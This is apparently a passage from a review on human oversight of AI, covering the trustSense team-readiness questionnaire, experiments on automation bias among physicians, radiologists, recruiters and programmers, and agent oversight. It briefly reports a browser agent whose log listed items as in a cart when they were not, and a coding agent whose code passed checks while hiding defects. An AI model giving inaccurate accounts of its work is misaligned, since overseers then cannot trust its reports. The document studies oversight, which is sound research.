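Fotis and colleagues published all 24 questions for technical teams. Each is a statement that respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some concern facts that an assessor could look up, such as whether the team scores above 95% for compliance in regular audits. Another combines recovering from an incident within 24 hours, meeting project deadlines and keeping a success rate above 90%, so a team that recovers quickly but misses its deadlines cannot answer it accurately.

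None of the 24 questions covers whether anyone on the team can override or stop the AI system, or has ever done so. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard threats to a test's validity: it can leave out part of what it is supposed to measure, and its scores can depend on things it isn't supposed to measure. The questionnaire has both problems, since it leaves out stopping the system and its scores depend partly on project deadlines.

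Three questions are reverse-coded, so agreeing with them lowers the score. Reverse-coding is a common way to catch people who agree with everything. But one of the three is the statement that technological failures do not lead to a drop in the team's performance, and agreeing with that is a sign of resilience. A very resilient team would strongly agree with both resilience questions, score 5 on one and 1 on the other, and average 3. Kioskli and colleagues do not print the questions that trustSense uses, so they may have corrected this mistake.

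### Advice by level

The average score puts the team on a level. In the earlier version, 4.5 and above is Very High, 3.5 to 4.49 High, 2.5 to 3.49 Moderate, 1.5 to 2.49 Low, and anything less Very Low. (There is also a "Negligible" level for scores below 1, which nobody can get because the lowest answer is 1.) The advice from trustSense depends on the level and the type of team:

| Score | Technical teams | Domain users | Cybersecurity teams |
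|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Ethics awareness, risk identification, basic governance | Awareness of AI's limits, basic compliance | Awareness programmes, introductory workshops, simple guidelines |
| Middle | Clear roles, performance indicators, working together on incidents | Standard documentation, bias reviews | Structured feedback, resilience checkpoints, open communication |
| High | Mentoring, knowledge sharing, advanced monitoring tools | Wider use of their processes, work with other teams, a part in governance | Leadership roles, contact with outside peers, mentoring |

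Most of this is reasonable, but averaging lets high scores offset low ones, as in AI_TAF, so a team can get the wrong advice. For example, radiologists who scored 1 for interpreting the software's output and 5 for everything else would average 4.7. They would be advised to share their practices with other teams, even though they need training in how to read the output.

### One link for the whole team

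In a large team, everyone opens the same link, which contains a code for the team and nothing about the person. The browser calculates the respondent's score and sends it to the server as a single number. The server adds this number to a running sum, adds one to a count, and discards the number. It keeps no names or IP addresses. The risk assessor logs in to a dashboard that shows the team's average and how it has changed.

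This protects staff much better than HRM's inventory, which listed each person's score beside their name. But it can still reveal an individual's score, although Kioskli and colleagues call identifying individuals "architecturally impossible". Suppose nine people have answered with an average of 3.9, for a total of 35.1. If a tenth person's answer lowers the average to 3.8, the total becomes 38, so that person scored 38 − 35.1 = 2.9.

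Anyone who sees the sum and count before and after an answer can do this subtraction. If they also know that the last person to answer was a technician just back from leave, they know whose score it was. Someone who sees only averages rounded to one decimal place learns less, because the tenth score could be anywhere from about 1.95 to 3.85. The first person to answer has no protection, since the average of one score is that score. The server could prevent most of this by hiding the results until a round of answers has closed.

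The design also discards useful information. Ten people who all score 3 have the same sum as five who score 1 and five who score 5, so the server cannot distinguish the two teams. Yet half the members of the second team think the team is badly unprepared, which is well worth discussing. The server also cannot detect whether one person has answered twice.

### An answer in front of the manager

In teams of two to eight people, the team manager instead collects everyone's views, usually at a meeting, and submits one consensus answer. Kioskli and colleagues give the example of a hospital unit with five clinicians who use AI to help with diagnosis. The server receives no information about any individual clinician, but the manager and the other clinicians hear what each one says.

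This could easily push the score up. A junior doctor may not want to tell the head of the unit that nobody there really understands the software's output. The manager may also be answerable for the system, and under AI_TAF a good team score can lower the system's risk rating. A consensus also hides disagreement, even when the manager wants honest answers. If four clinicians think they could spot a biased result and the fifth describes one they all missed last week, the fifth clinician's account should count for more.

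A small team could avoid much of this by first answering anonymously on paper. Someone outside the unit could collect the sheets and start the meeting with the questions where answers differed most.

### Testing the software with invented teams

Kioskli and colleagues first asked experts and practitioners from several sectors to check that the questions were clear and complete. They then tested the software with invented teams, or "personas". Scripts filled in the questionnaires as teams at different levels of maturity would, and recorded the resulting scores and advice.

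The scores rose with the maturity of the personas. The attacker questionnaire gave similar results. The software classed nine of the ten simulated attackers at the lowest level as "insufficient" and one as "basic". It classed all ten at the second-highest level as "experienced".

This shows that the software calculates properly and matches the advice to the score. It doesn't show whether the score measures oversight, because the scripts supplied high answers for the mature teams. A questionnaire on an unrelated subject would pass the same test if its scripts did the same. Kioskli and colleagues used scripts partly to avoid collecting personal data, but testing whether a high score goes with good oversight requires real people.

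### The hospital pilot

Real people took part in a pilot at a medium-sized European health-care provider that uses an AI diagnostic tool. The team that develops and maintains the tool's algorithms scored 3.9 out of 5, and the cybersecurity team scored 3.5. Kioskli and colleagues call these scores "Intermediate–High" and "Intermediate", though both would be High in the earlier version. The pilot did not include clinicians, who use the tool's output to treat patients.

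The technical team was weakest on resilience and openness to interventions, and the cybersecurity team on motivation and commitment. Management responded with resilience workshops and mentoring between the teams. Three months later, scores on these dimensions had risen by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

These gains are small. If five people each answered two questions on resilience, three or four of the ten answers rising by one step would produce them. Scores selected for being low also tend to rise the next time, because some were low by chance. People who have just attended a resilience workshop also know which answer is expected. The pilot had no comparison group to separate these effects from real improvement, and Kioskli and colleagues do not report the size of either team.

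The first set of scores is hard to interpret too. If the published questions are weighted equally, a team that ticked "agree" every time would score 3.8, and its weakest dimensions would be the three with a reverse-coded question (resilience, access to resources and openness to interventions). The technical team's result looks quite similar. The team may well have answered carefully, but the reported figures cannot rule out that it ticked "agree" for most questions. Kioskli and colleagues instead take its low scores as a sign that it had rarely rehearsed its contingency plans.

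It is also unclear where the scores for separate dimensions came from. The paper says each browser sends the server only one overall number, which isn't enough to work out a team's resilience. Either the software sends more than the paper describes, or the hospital collected these scores some other way.

Most importantly, the pilot did not measure oversight. Kioskli and colleagues do not report whether either team caught more of the diagnostic tool's errors after the workshops, or could stop it faster. They call the combined results "strong evidence" of the assessment tool's robustness and practical value, but they also acknowledge biased self-reports, incomplete testing of the questionnaire, and a period too short to link the scores to outcomes such as fewer incidents.

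The school assessment gives even less supporting detail. Anagnostopoulou and colleagues give no score to support the teachers' Very High rating and describe no test of the teachers.

### Believing you can and being able to

Several studies have compared self-reports, which record what people believe about their skill, with the skill itself. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan a self-report and a multiple-choice test. In the self-report, participants rated statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks." In one test question, they had to choose which of four classroom tasks called for a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. The two measures were only weakly correlated, and some groups of teachers overestimated their skill while others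 underestimated it.

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three other studies, with 2,765 people in total, and found a correlation of 0.055 between self-rated and tested AI literacy (95% confidence interval -0.047 to 0.156). With a correlation that low, an employer can learn almost nothing about people's test scores from their self-ratings. All three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-report scale, so other scales might predict test scores better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' self-reports also did not predict how they managed their use of AI during a science task or how well they did on it.

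Self-reports can work, though. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) introduced a 13-item scale covering whether people verify AI output, want to understand it and reflect on how they use it. When people fact-checked claims with a GPT model, those with higher scores did more checking and judged the claims slightly more accurately. This may be because the scale covers habits closely related to the task, while most of the trustSense dimensions, such as integrity or access to resources, are much less directly related.

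None of these studies tested trustSense, and all scored individuals. People might judge their team more accurately than themselves because they see their colleagues' mistakes, or less accurately because they don't know what the others do. Kioskli and colleagues have no data on this, so a high score is little reason to assume that a team is good at oversight.

### What a validity test would look like

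Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges of Human Oversight* that oversight staff should detect malfunctions or rights violations, such as discriminatory decisions, and intervene. Researchers could test teams on both abilities and check whether those with higher trustSense scores do better.

To test detection, a hospital could take 100 old X-rays with known diagnoses and show them to a team with the software's markings. On 20 of them, the markings would be wrong. The 80 correct ones matter as well because, as Peh and colleagues point out, a test that counts only the errors people catch rewards them for being suspicious of everything. They recommend a standard measure from signal detection theory:

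d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of wrong markings that the team rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct markings that it rejects. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose one team rejects 16 of the 20 wrong markings and 8 of the 80 correct ones. Its rates are 80% and 10%, and d′ is 2.1. A second team rejects 18 of the wrong markings and 72 of the correct ones. Both its rates are 90%, so d′ is 0. The second team caught more errors only because it rejected nearly everything, and it cannot tell a correct marking from a wrong one.

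To test intervention, the hospital could run a drill in which a copy of the software starts to fail, and time how long someone takes to stop it. A team that spots every wrong marking may still not know who is allowed to switch the software off.

In both tests, the team has to do the checking without the help of another AI system. In Peh and colleagues' trials, a language model that received a draft with planted errors, together with the source document, corrected all of them in every run. A team that pasted its work into such a model would get an excellent score without having checked anything. (Their own test of AI skills is not yet proven either, since the evidence for it comes from simulated candidates.)

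The researchers would then correlate the trustSense scores with d′ and with the times from the drill. The two teams in the hospital pilot would not be enough, because a straight line fits any two points. A study would need about 30 teams to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 teams for a correlation of 0.3. Kioskli and colleagues plan trials at several sites, with measurements before and after training, and want to compare the scores with incident logs. Logs are easier to collect than data from planted errors, but they contain only the errors that somebody noticed, so they would show no errors for a team that missed all of them.

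### A cheap way to start talking

For now, the case for trustSense is mainly practical. Kioskli and colleagues argue that most tools assess the AI system or the organisation's processes and pay little attention to whether the people overseeing the AI are ready. A team can fill in the questionnaire at one meeting and get advice at once, which suits small organisations that cannot afford a trial with planted errors. In the hospital pilot, management acted on the scores. Some kinds of oversight also have no proven alternative. Verí found no validated test of the full set of skills a person needs to supervise AI agents, such as limiting what an agent may do and recovering when it goes wrong.

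Verí also considers self-reports useful for finding out what training people need and how confident they feel, as long as nobody treats them as proof of skill. A team could use trustSense this way without calculating an average. Its members would find the questions they disagree about or cannot answer, and decide who should look into them. AI_TAF, however, uses the average to raise or lower a risk rating, and nobody has shown that the average is accurate enough for that.

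The numbers also leave out what people know about their own system. A technician who has noticed that the X-ray software misses small tumours on portable images can give the team a 2 for threat awareness, but the risk assessor receives only the score and never learns about the missed tumours.

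## Experiments on whether trained people catch AI errors

Human-centric methods assume that skilled, informed people oversee AI well. Researchers can test this by giving people AI output that contains known errors and counting how many they catch. Many of these experiments test for automation bias, or undue deference to a machine's suggestions.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias can lead to errors of commission or omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission by accepting the X-ray software's mark on healthy tissue, and an error of omission by overlooking a tumour because the software did not mark it.

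Someone who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a stricter measure, which counts only cases where a person switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one. Researchers can use it only if they record people's answers before showing them the advice.

### Experience helps, but not enough

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

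Expertise helped less in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the public 75.5%. Both figures include mistakes that people would have made without the AI. When the AI also explained its reasoning in words, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

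*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public and found a larger relative difference. The cadets' rate of automation bias was 3.9%, compared with 9.0% for the public. But the cadets were no less reluctant than the public to follow correct advice. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so the comparison cannot show what caused the gap.

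### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critically evaluating a language model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

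Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. They assessed the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the other group 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with error-free advice and 76.1% in the other group.

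These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group received sound advice on three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted gap on the other three was about 28 points. The averages also include physicians who never saw the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

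The trial shows that physicians with 20 hours of training can still be misled by wrong AI recommendations. It cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant received it. No group worked without AI either, so part of the gap between the groups may come from correct advice that the second group did not get. A physician who rejected a wrong recommendation would still tend to do worse than a colleague who received a correct one. The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but this design cannot separate that bias from the lack of correct advice.

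### Changing what the physician sees

The same group (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Some physicians, chosen at random, also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as well as an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

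*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the score covers all six cases and doesn't count the errors they caught. The traffic light also works only if the other models detect the mistake. If they make the same mistake, the light turns green and may make the physician trust the advice more.

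Explanations are another possible remedy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone. GPT-4 gave a second group only a diagnosis, a third group five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and a fourth group its step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The other two groups did not differ significantly from those who worked alone.

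When GPT-4's top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists who saw a list of possible diagnoses gave that top diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with about 30% when they saw the reasoning or the diagnosis alone. This happened even though the lists resemble good clinical practice, in which doctors are supposed to consider alternatives.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helps doctors find and correct its errors. But radiologists who saw only a diagnosis rejected wrong answers just as often. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%) or a list of diagnoses (65% for the top entry). The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for this, but not a significant one in the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Much of the benefit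 may therefore have come from GPT-4's more accurate answers rather than from doctors catching more errors.

### Recruiters and bankers

Discrimination is harder to catch than a wrong diagnosis, because each decision may look reasonable on its own. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had already spent five minutes adding up numbers and decided how much of a loan to repay.

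About a third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third had a "generic" AI system that took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest had a "fair" system that ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports that, despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women somewhat. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce nationality bias.

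The professionals often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. But over many decisions, advice that people often reject can still change who gets hired. An employer who saw recruiters overrule the software every day might conclude that oversight was working while the software was still biasing their choices against women.

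Participants also had a small reason to follow the generic, discriminatory system. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and this system predicted performance with about 91% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the fair one. In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI system.

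### Programmers and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people checked an AI's work. Their 36 participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. In two tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions explained that those checks covered only basic functions.

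Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants rarely failed for lack of checking. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the compulsory checks, but in 23 of these the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. Participants obtained evidence that could expose the defect in only 35 cases, and they misread it in five of those.

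In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A test with a cancelled charge would miss this mistake, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should be zero.

Programming skill seemed to help, though the groups were small. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

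Feedback may help too. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions were wrong, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They aimed their checks better and recognised more of the defects, though they did not check more often. The study had no group without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

The benefit of seeing the agent fail may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it only weakly suggests that a single success can restore people's trust.

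### Five parts of oversight capacity

People who miss an error may lack different things. An overseer needs to know the system's limits, have the information that would reveal an error, have enough time, have the authority to overrule the system, and want to use it. Someone who has four of these may still stop nothing. A hospital could test them separately for its X-ray software:

| What the radiologist needs | A way to test it |
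|---|---|
| Knowledge of the limits | Ask which kinds of image the software gets wrong, and compare the answers with its record |
| Information | Plant errors, give half the radiologists the patient's earlier scans, and compare how many they find |
| Time | Vary the minutes allowed per scan |
| Authority | Run a drill in which a junior radiologist has to overrule the software, and note who else must agree |
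| Motivation | Compare the errors found with and without a target for scans per hour |

Telling people about a system's limits can help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI in an invented medical task. But the recruiters and bankers were also warned, and the biased system they used still influenced them; a general warning does not identify which recommendation is wrong.

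The evidence is mixed on whether having more time helps people catch AI errors. Participants in the coding study spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, but fixing the defect itself takes time. *Stuck on Suggestions* finds that time pressure increases automation bias in some settings but not others. The effort needed to correct an error may matter more. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

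These experiments are least informative about the authority to overrule an AI, because participants could do so without asking anyone. A junior radiologist or a new recruiter may not have that freedom. TechDispatch (2025), a European briefing on human oversight, warns against assuming that operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have "fitting intentions". The interviews with recruiters and bankers give some reason to doubt the assumption about intentions, at least where fairness conflicts with the employer's interests.

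### When errors are rare

Suppose the X-ray software makes one error in every 100 outputs. A radiologist catches 80% of the errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of the correct outputs. This radiologist performs slightly better than the stronger team in the earlier d′ example.

Out of 1,000 outputs, 10 are wrong, and the radiologist catches eight of them. The radiologist also flags about 50 of the 990 correct outputs. So only eight of the roughly 58 flagged outputs, or 14%, are wrong.

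If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the hospital spends nearly ten hours finding eight errors. That may be worthwhile for missed tumours but not for a chatbot's spelling mistakes. The investigation matters because an alarm alone is poor evidence of an error. If the software gave only yes-or-no answers and the radiologist reversed each one that looked wrong without investigating, there would be about 52 errors instead of 10.

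Most experiments use a much higher error rate than this, since researchers would otherwise need thousands of cases. In both physician trials, half the recommendations could be wrong. At that error rate, 94% of the same radiologist's alarms would be real. If 86% of alarms in a hospital are false, staff may stop raising them or colleagues may stop listening. The 80% detection rate could also fall if long runs of correct output make people less watchful.

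### Can oversight rules give false assurance?

A company can cite human review as a safeguard even if the reviewers catch very little. For example, it might deploy a biased hiring system because a recruiter makes the final decision, although the Italian and German professionals let much of such a system's bias through. The recruiter then takes the blame for decisions that the software influenced. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's planned AI Act, argued for using human overseers only where their efficacy "is proven for a given case".

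*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that people can get worse at overseeing AI as they use it. People who leave a task to AI get less practice at it, so they become less able to notice when the AI does it badly. Constant requests for approval also cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop reading what they approve. Much of this evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from people's own reports. Some critics expect users to adapt, as they did to search engines.

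Mitchell and colleagues still think oversight can work if organisations design the task, the tools and the incentives for it. They want reviewers to record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and to approve only decisions that need a person. Employers would plant known errors to check whether reviewers were still alert, and give reviewers breaks and regular practice without AI. Nobody could grant an approval they benefit from. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring the decisions that people and AI reach together, which could reveal a bias that no single decision shows.

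The experiments support part of this reply. Accuracy ratings improved physicians' scores, and how often radiologists followed wrong diagnoses varied widely with the format of the advice. But these gains were partial, and Mitchell and colleagues have not tested their measures together. A rule that only requires a person to be present would not secure these gains.

Whether weak oversight is better than none depends on what the organisation would otherwise do. If a hospital would have run its software unsupervised, adding a radiologist who catches 40% of the errors clearly makes patients safer. If it would have rejected the software or demanded a better version, relying on the radiologist's approval makes them less safe. Walter's demand for proof is therefore reasonable for high-stakes uses, especially as the burden of running a trial with planted errors is small compared with the harm of a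 missed tumour.

### From single recommendations to agents

The medical and hiring experiments used advice that a person can judge in a few minutes. AI agents in 2026 may work for hours, or in teams, and leave a long record of what they did. The coding study is closer to this kind of work, but its tasks were short and its agent wrote one function at a time.

An agent's log of its actions can mislead people. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes and believed the agent's log, which listed all three items as in the cart when only two were. In a later study, also with 12 people, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they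 were more confident than with the old display.

Experienced users do more than review the result. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and checked the code afterwards. But some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which can leave silent defects undetected.

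Even a small chance of error at each step also adds up over a long job. If an agent takes 200 steps and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, 87% of its jobs will contain at least one error. Suppose a reviewer checks every step and catches 80% of the errors. A third of the jobs would still contain an uncaught error, and each job would produce about ten false alarms.

This calculation treats the steps as independent, but later steps often build on an early mistake, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Few people would check 200 steps carefully anyway.

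Not all agents have such freedom. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 systems in use, of which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The experiments on single recommendations are a fair guide to these shorter-running systems. They also give good reason to expect that people will confidently accept plausible mistakes from agents that work for hours, but the detection rates they measured do not apply to those agents.

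Some remedies will not carry over to long agent tasks either. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. A radiologist can do this by reading a scan first, but a reviewer can't do six hours of an agent's work before checking it. Reviewers could instead write down beforehand the requirements a correct result must meet, such as a refund cancelling a charge, and then test for them. Dissanayake and colleagues propose related software that shows which requirements no test has covered, but they have not yet tried it.

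## Letting users set the priorities in THEMIS 5.0

People who check an AI system's output cannot change the system itself. THEMIS 5.0, an EU project that ran from October 2023 to September 2026, tried to give users a say in what developers improve. Developers often cannot make a system fairer, more accurate and more robust (stable when conditions change) all at once, so the project's chatbot asks users which of these qualities matter most.

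The project worked in hospitals that predict patients' risks, ports that predict when ships will arrive, and newsrooms that use AI to detect disinformation. ATC lists a medical university in Plovdiv, Bulgaria, and the Athens-Macedonian News Agency among the project's partners. Fundación Valenciaport's *THEMIS 5.0* describes plans for a pilot in the port of Valencia. The project also built prototypes of parts that AI-TMF had only outlined, such as automatic checks of fairness and accuracy.

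### What people asked for

CORDIS's *Human-centered Trustworthiness Optimisation in Hybrid Decision Support*, the EU's summary of the project up to March 2025, gives two figures for participation and does not explain the difference. The first is "over 270 participants across 8 countries" who contributed through co-creation activities, and the second is 188 participants in eight countries who co-designed solutions. The larger figure may include people who tried early versions of the chatbot in "living labs", or the smaller one may be out of date. Neither figure separates participants who would use such systems at work from citizens affected by them.

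Ruston McAleer and Borotis, who work for two of the project's partners, summarise what the professionals wanted. Clinicians asked for high overall accuracy and a way to tell real medical differences from bias, for example when a model predicts different heart attack risks for men and women. Journalists had noticed that accuracy varied between languages. Port operators wanted predictions that stay reliable when conditions change, and warned against favouring certain vessels or companies.

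In response, the project measures accuracy for the whole system, for each group, and for each individual output. The measure for individual outputs could show a journalist that a particular verdict is unreliable, the kind of information teachers on the FAITH school platform lacked. The project is also developing a Fairness Evaluator to explain in words whether a gap between groups comes from the data, the model or the circumstances.

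Fikardos, Lepenioti and colleagues (2025) worked with four representatives of a port, a media organisation and a hospital, and report in *Trustworthiness Optimisation Process* that the port was more interested in fairness and explainability. This differs from the emphasis on robustness in Ruston McAleer and Borotis's account, so a port's priorities may depend on who speaks for it. The chatbot asks only about fairness, accuracy and robustness, so a port planner who cares most about explainability would have no way to rank it.

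### From a conversation to a change in the model

The chatbot, called the Persona Analyser, asks people about their preferences. ATC first planned for it to predict these from people's profiles. The chatbot explains technical ideas through everyday examples and then sums up the person's priorities in a phrase, such as "fairness over robustness". Users wanted a short summary like this, with the details available on request.

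The Trustworthiness Optimisation Process (TOP), which Fikardos and colleagues designed, can then turn such a preference into a change in the model. It has four stages: identify, assess, explore and enhance. Suppose a port planner tells the chatbot that accuracy matters more than fairness. (The planner and the figures that follow are invented, since the port in the project leaned towards fairness.)

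In the first stage, staff fill in standard forms, called cards, that describe the system's purpose, data and models and the known methods for improving it. They also record legal requirements, business targets and the planner's preference.

In the second stage, developers measure how well the system works and assess its risks. They find that predicted arrival times are off by an average of 1 hour for ships from large shipping lines, which make up 80% of arrivals, and by 3 hours for ships from small firms. The model's training data include far fewer voyages by small firms.

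The third stage is a search for remedies. One possibility is reweighting, which makes the small firms' voyages count for more when the model is trained. The developers test a mild and a strong version on a copy of the system:

| Option | Error, large lines | Error, small firms | Average error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1.0 h | 3.0 h | 1.4 h | 2.0 h |
| Mild reweighting | 1.3 h | 2.3 h | 1.5 h | 1.0 h |
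| Strong reweighting | 1.5 h | 2.0 h | 1.6 h | 0.5 h |

TOP first drops any option that breaks a requirement. It then ranks the rest, using the organisation's or supervisor's preferences as weights that add up to 1. One simple way is to score each option on each quality from 0 (the worst on the list) to 1 (the best), multiply each score by that quality's weight, and add the results. The three options score 1, 0.5 and 0 for accuracy, and 0, 0.67 and 1 for fairness, which is measured by the gap.

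If accuracy has a weight of 0.7 and fairness 0.3, the current model scores highest, at 0.70, and nothing changes. If the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, mild reweighting scores highest, at 0.58, compared with 0.55 for the current model. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7, strong reweighting scores highest.

Accuracy comes first in both of the first two cases, but the decisions differ. The process therefore has to account for how much more the planner values accuracy than fairness, as well as which comes first. Neither ATC nor Fikardos and colleagues give a rule for turning a conversation into weights.

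In the last stage, a human supervisor sees the tested options and picks one. Engineers apply it, update the cards and monitor the result. The planner is consulted but doesn't make the decision, and the weights may be based on the supervisor's preferences rather than the planner's.

Fikardos and colleagues tested TOP on an imaginary bank that predicts whether its clients earn more than $50,000 a year, using US census data from 1994. They checked for bias between the sexes, excluded four remedies that made the predictions too inaccurate, and ranked the rest with VIKOR, which considers an option's worst shortfall as well as its total shortfall. (VIKOR ranks the same options first in the three port cases.) The top-ranked remedy changed with the weights, and they acknowledge that the ranking method and its settings can change it too.

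The ranking also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone adds a remedy to the port's list that nobody would choose, with an average error of 2.4 hours and a gap of 2 hours. It widens the accuracy scale, so the other three options now score 1, 0.9 and 0.8 for accuracy. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy, the current model falls from first place to third, behind both kinds of reweighting, even though the planner's preference has not changed. A port could prevent this by setting a maximum average error of 2 hours, which would remove the bad remedy before the ranking starts.

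### Tracing a weakness to its harm

AI_TAF rates each part of a system separately and so misses faults that spread from one part to another. Spyderisk, a risk assessment tool from the University of Southampton, is designed to trace them. Senior and Taylor describe a version of it in *Patterns for Semi-Automated Trustworthiness Risk Assessment of AI Systems in Cyber-Physical Environments*. The user draws a diagram of the system, including its data, software, computers and people, and the tool compares the diagram with a library of patterns. Each pattern specifies which parts must be connected, what has to go wrong with one of them, and what happens as a result.

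The result of one pattern can be the cause of the next, which produces a chain. At the port, it might run like this:

1. Somebody corrupts the records of past arrivals that the model learns from.
2. The training algorithm becomes unreliable because its input is wrong.
3. The algorithm gives the model the wrong parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions).
4. The model becomes unreliable.
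5. The predicted arrival times are inaccurate.

The chain also shows where to intervene. If the port validates the model before using it, staff can detect the wrong parameters before bad predictions reach the planners.

Spyderisk estimates likelihoods from how far the user says each part can be trusted. It raises the likelihood of a threat whenever it finds a more likely cause, and repeats this until no likelihood rises further. Five moderately likely causes therefore seem to count for no more than one, which would understate the risk if the causes are independent.

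Users' priorities can also affect the results here, because the person who draws the diagram sets the severity of each consequence. A port that cares most about fairness could give a loss of fairness a high impact, which would move the threats that lead to it up the list. But Senior and Taylor's first additions for AI concentrate on accuracy and fairness, so a user who told the chatbot to put robustness first would get less help from the tool.

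### Hard questions for users

ATC reports that non-technical users have trouble with trade-offs, which is hardly surprising if they are asked whether they prefer fairness or accuracy. The port's test results allow a much better question: would the planner accept an average error that is 6 minutes larger if the error for small firms fell by 42 minutes? That is the choice between the current model and mild reweighting, and someone who works at the port could give a sensible answer.

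But nobody can ask this question until developers have tested the remedies. Under TOP, the planner states a preference at the start and the supervisor sees the results at the end. Asking the planner again after the tests would help, and would avoid guessing the weights.

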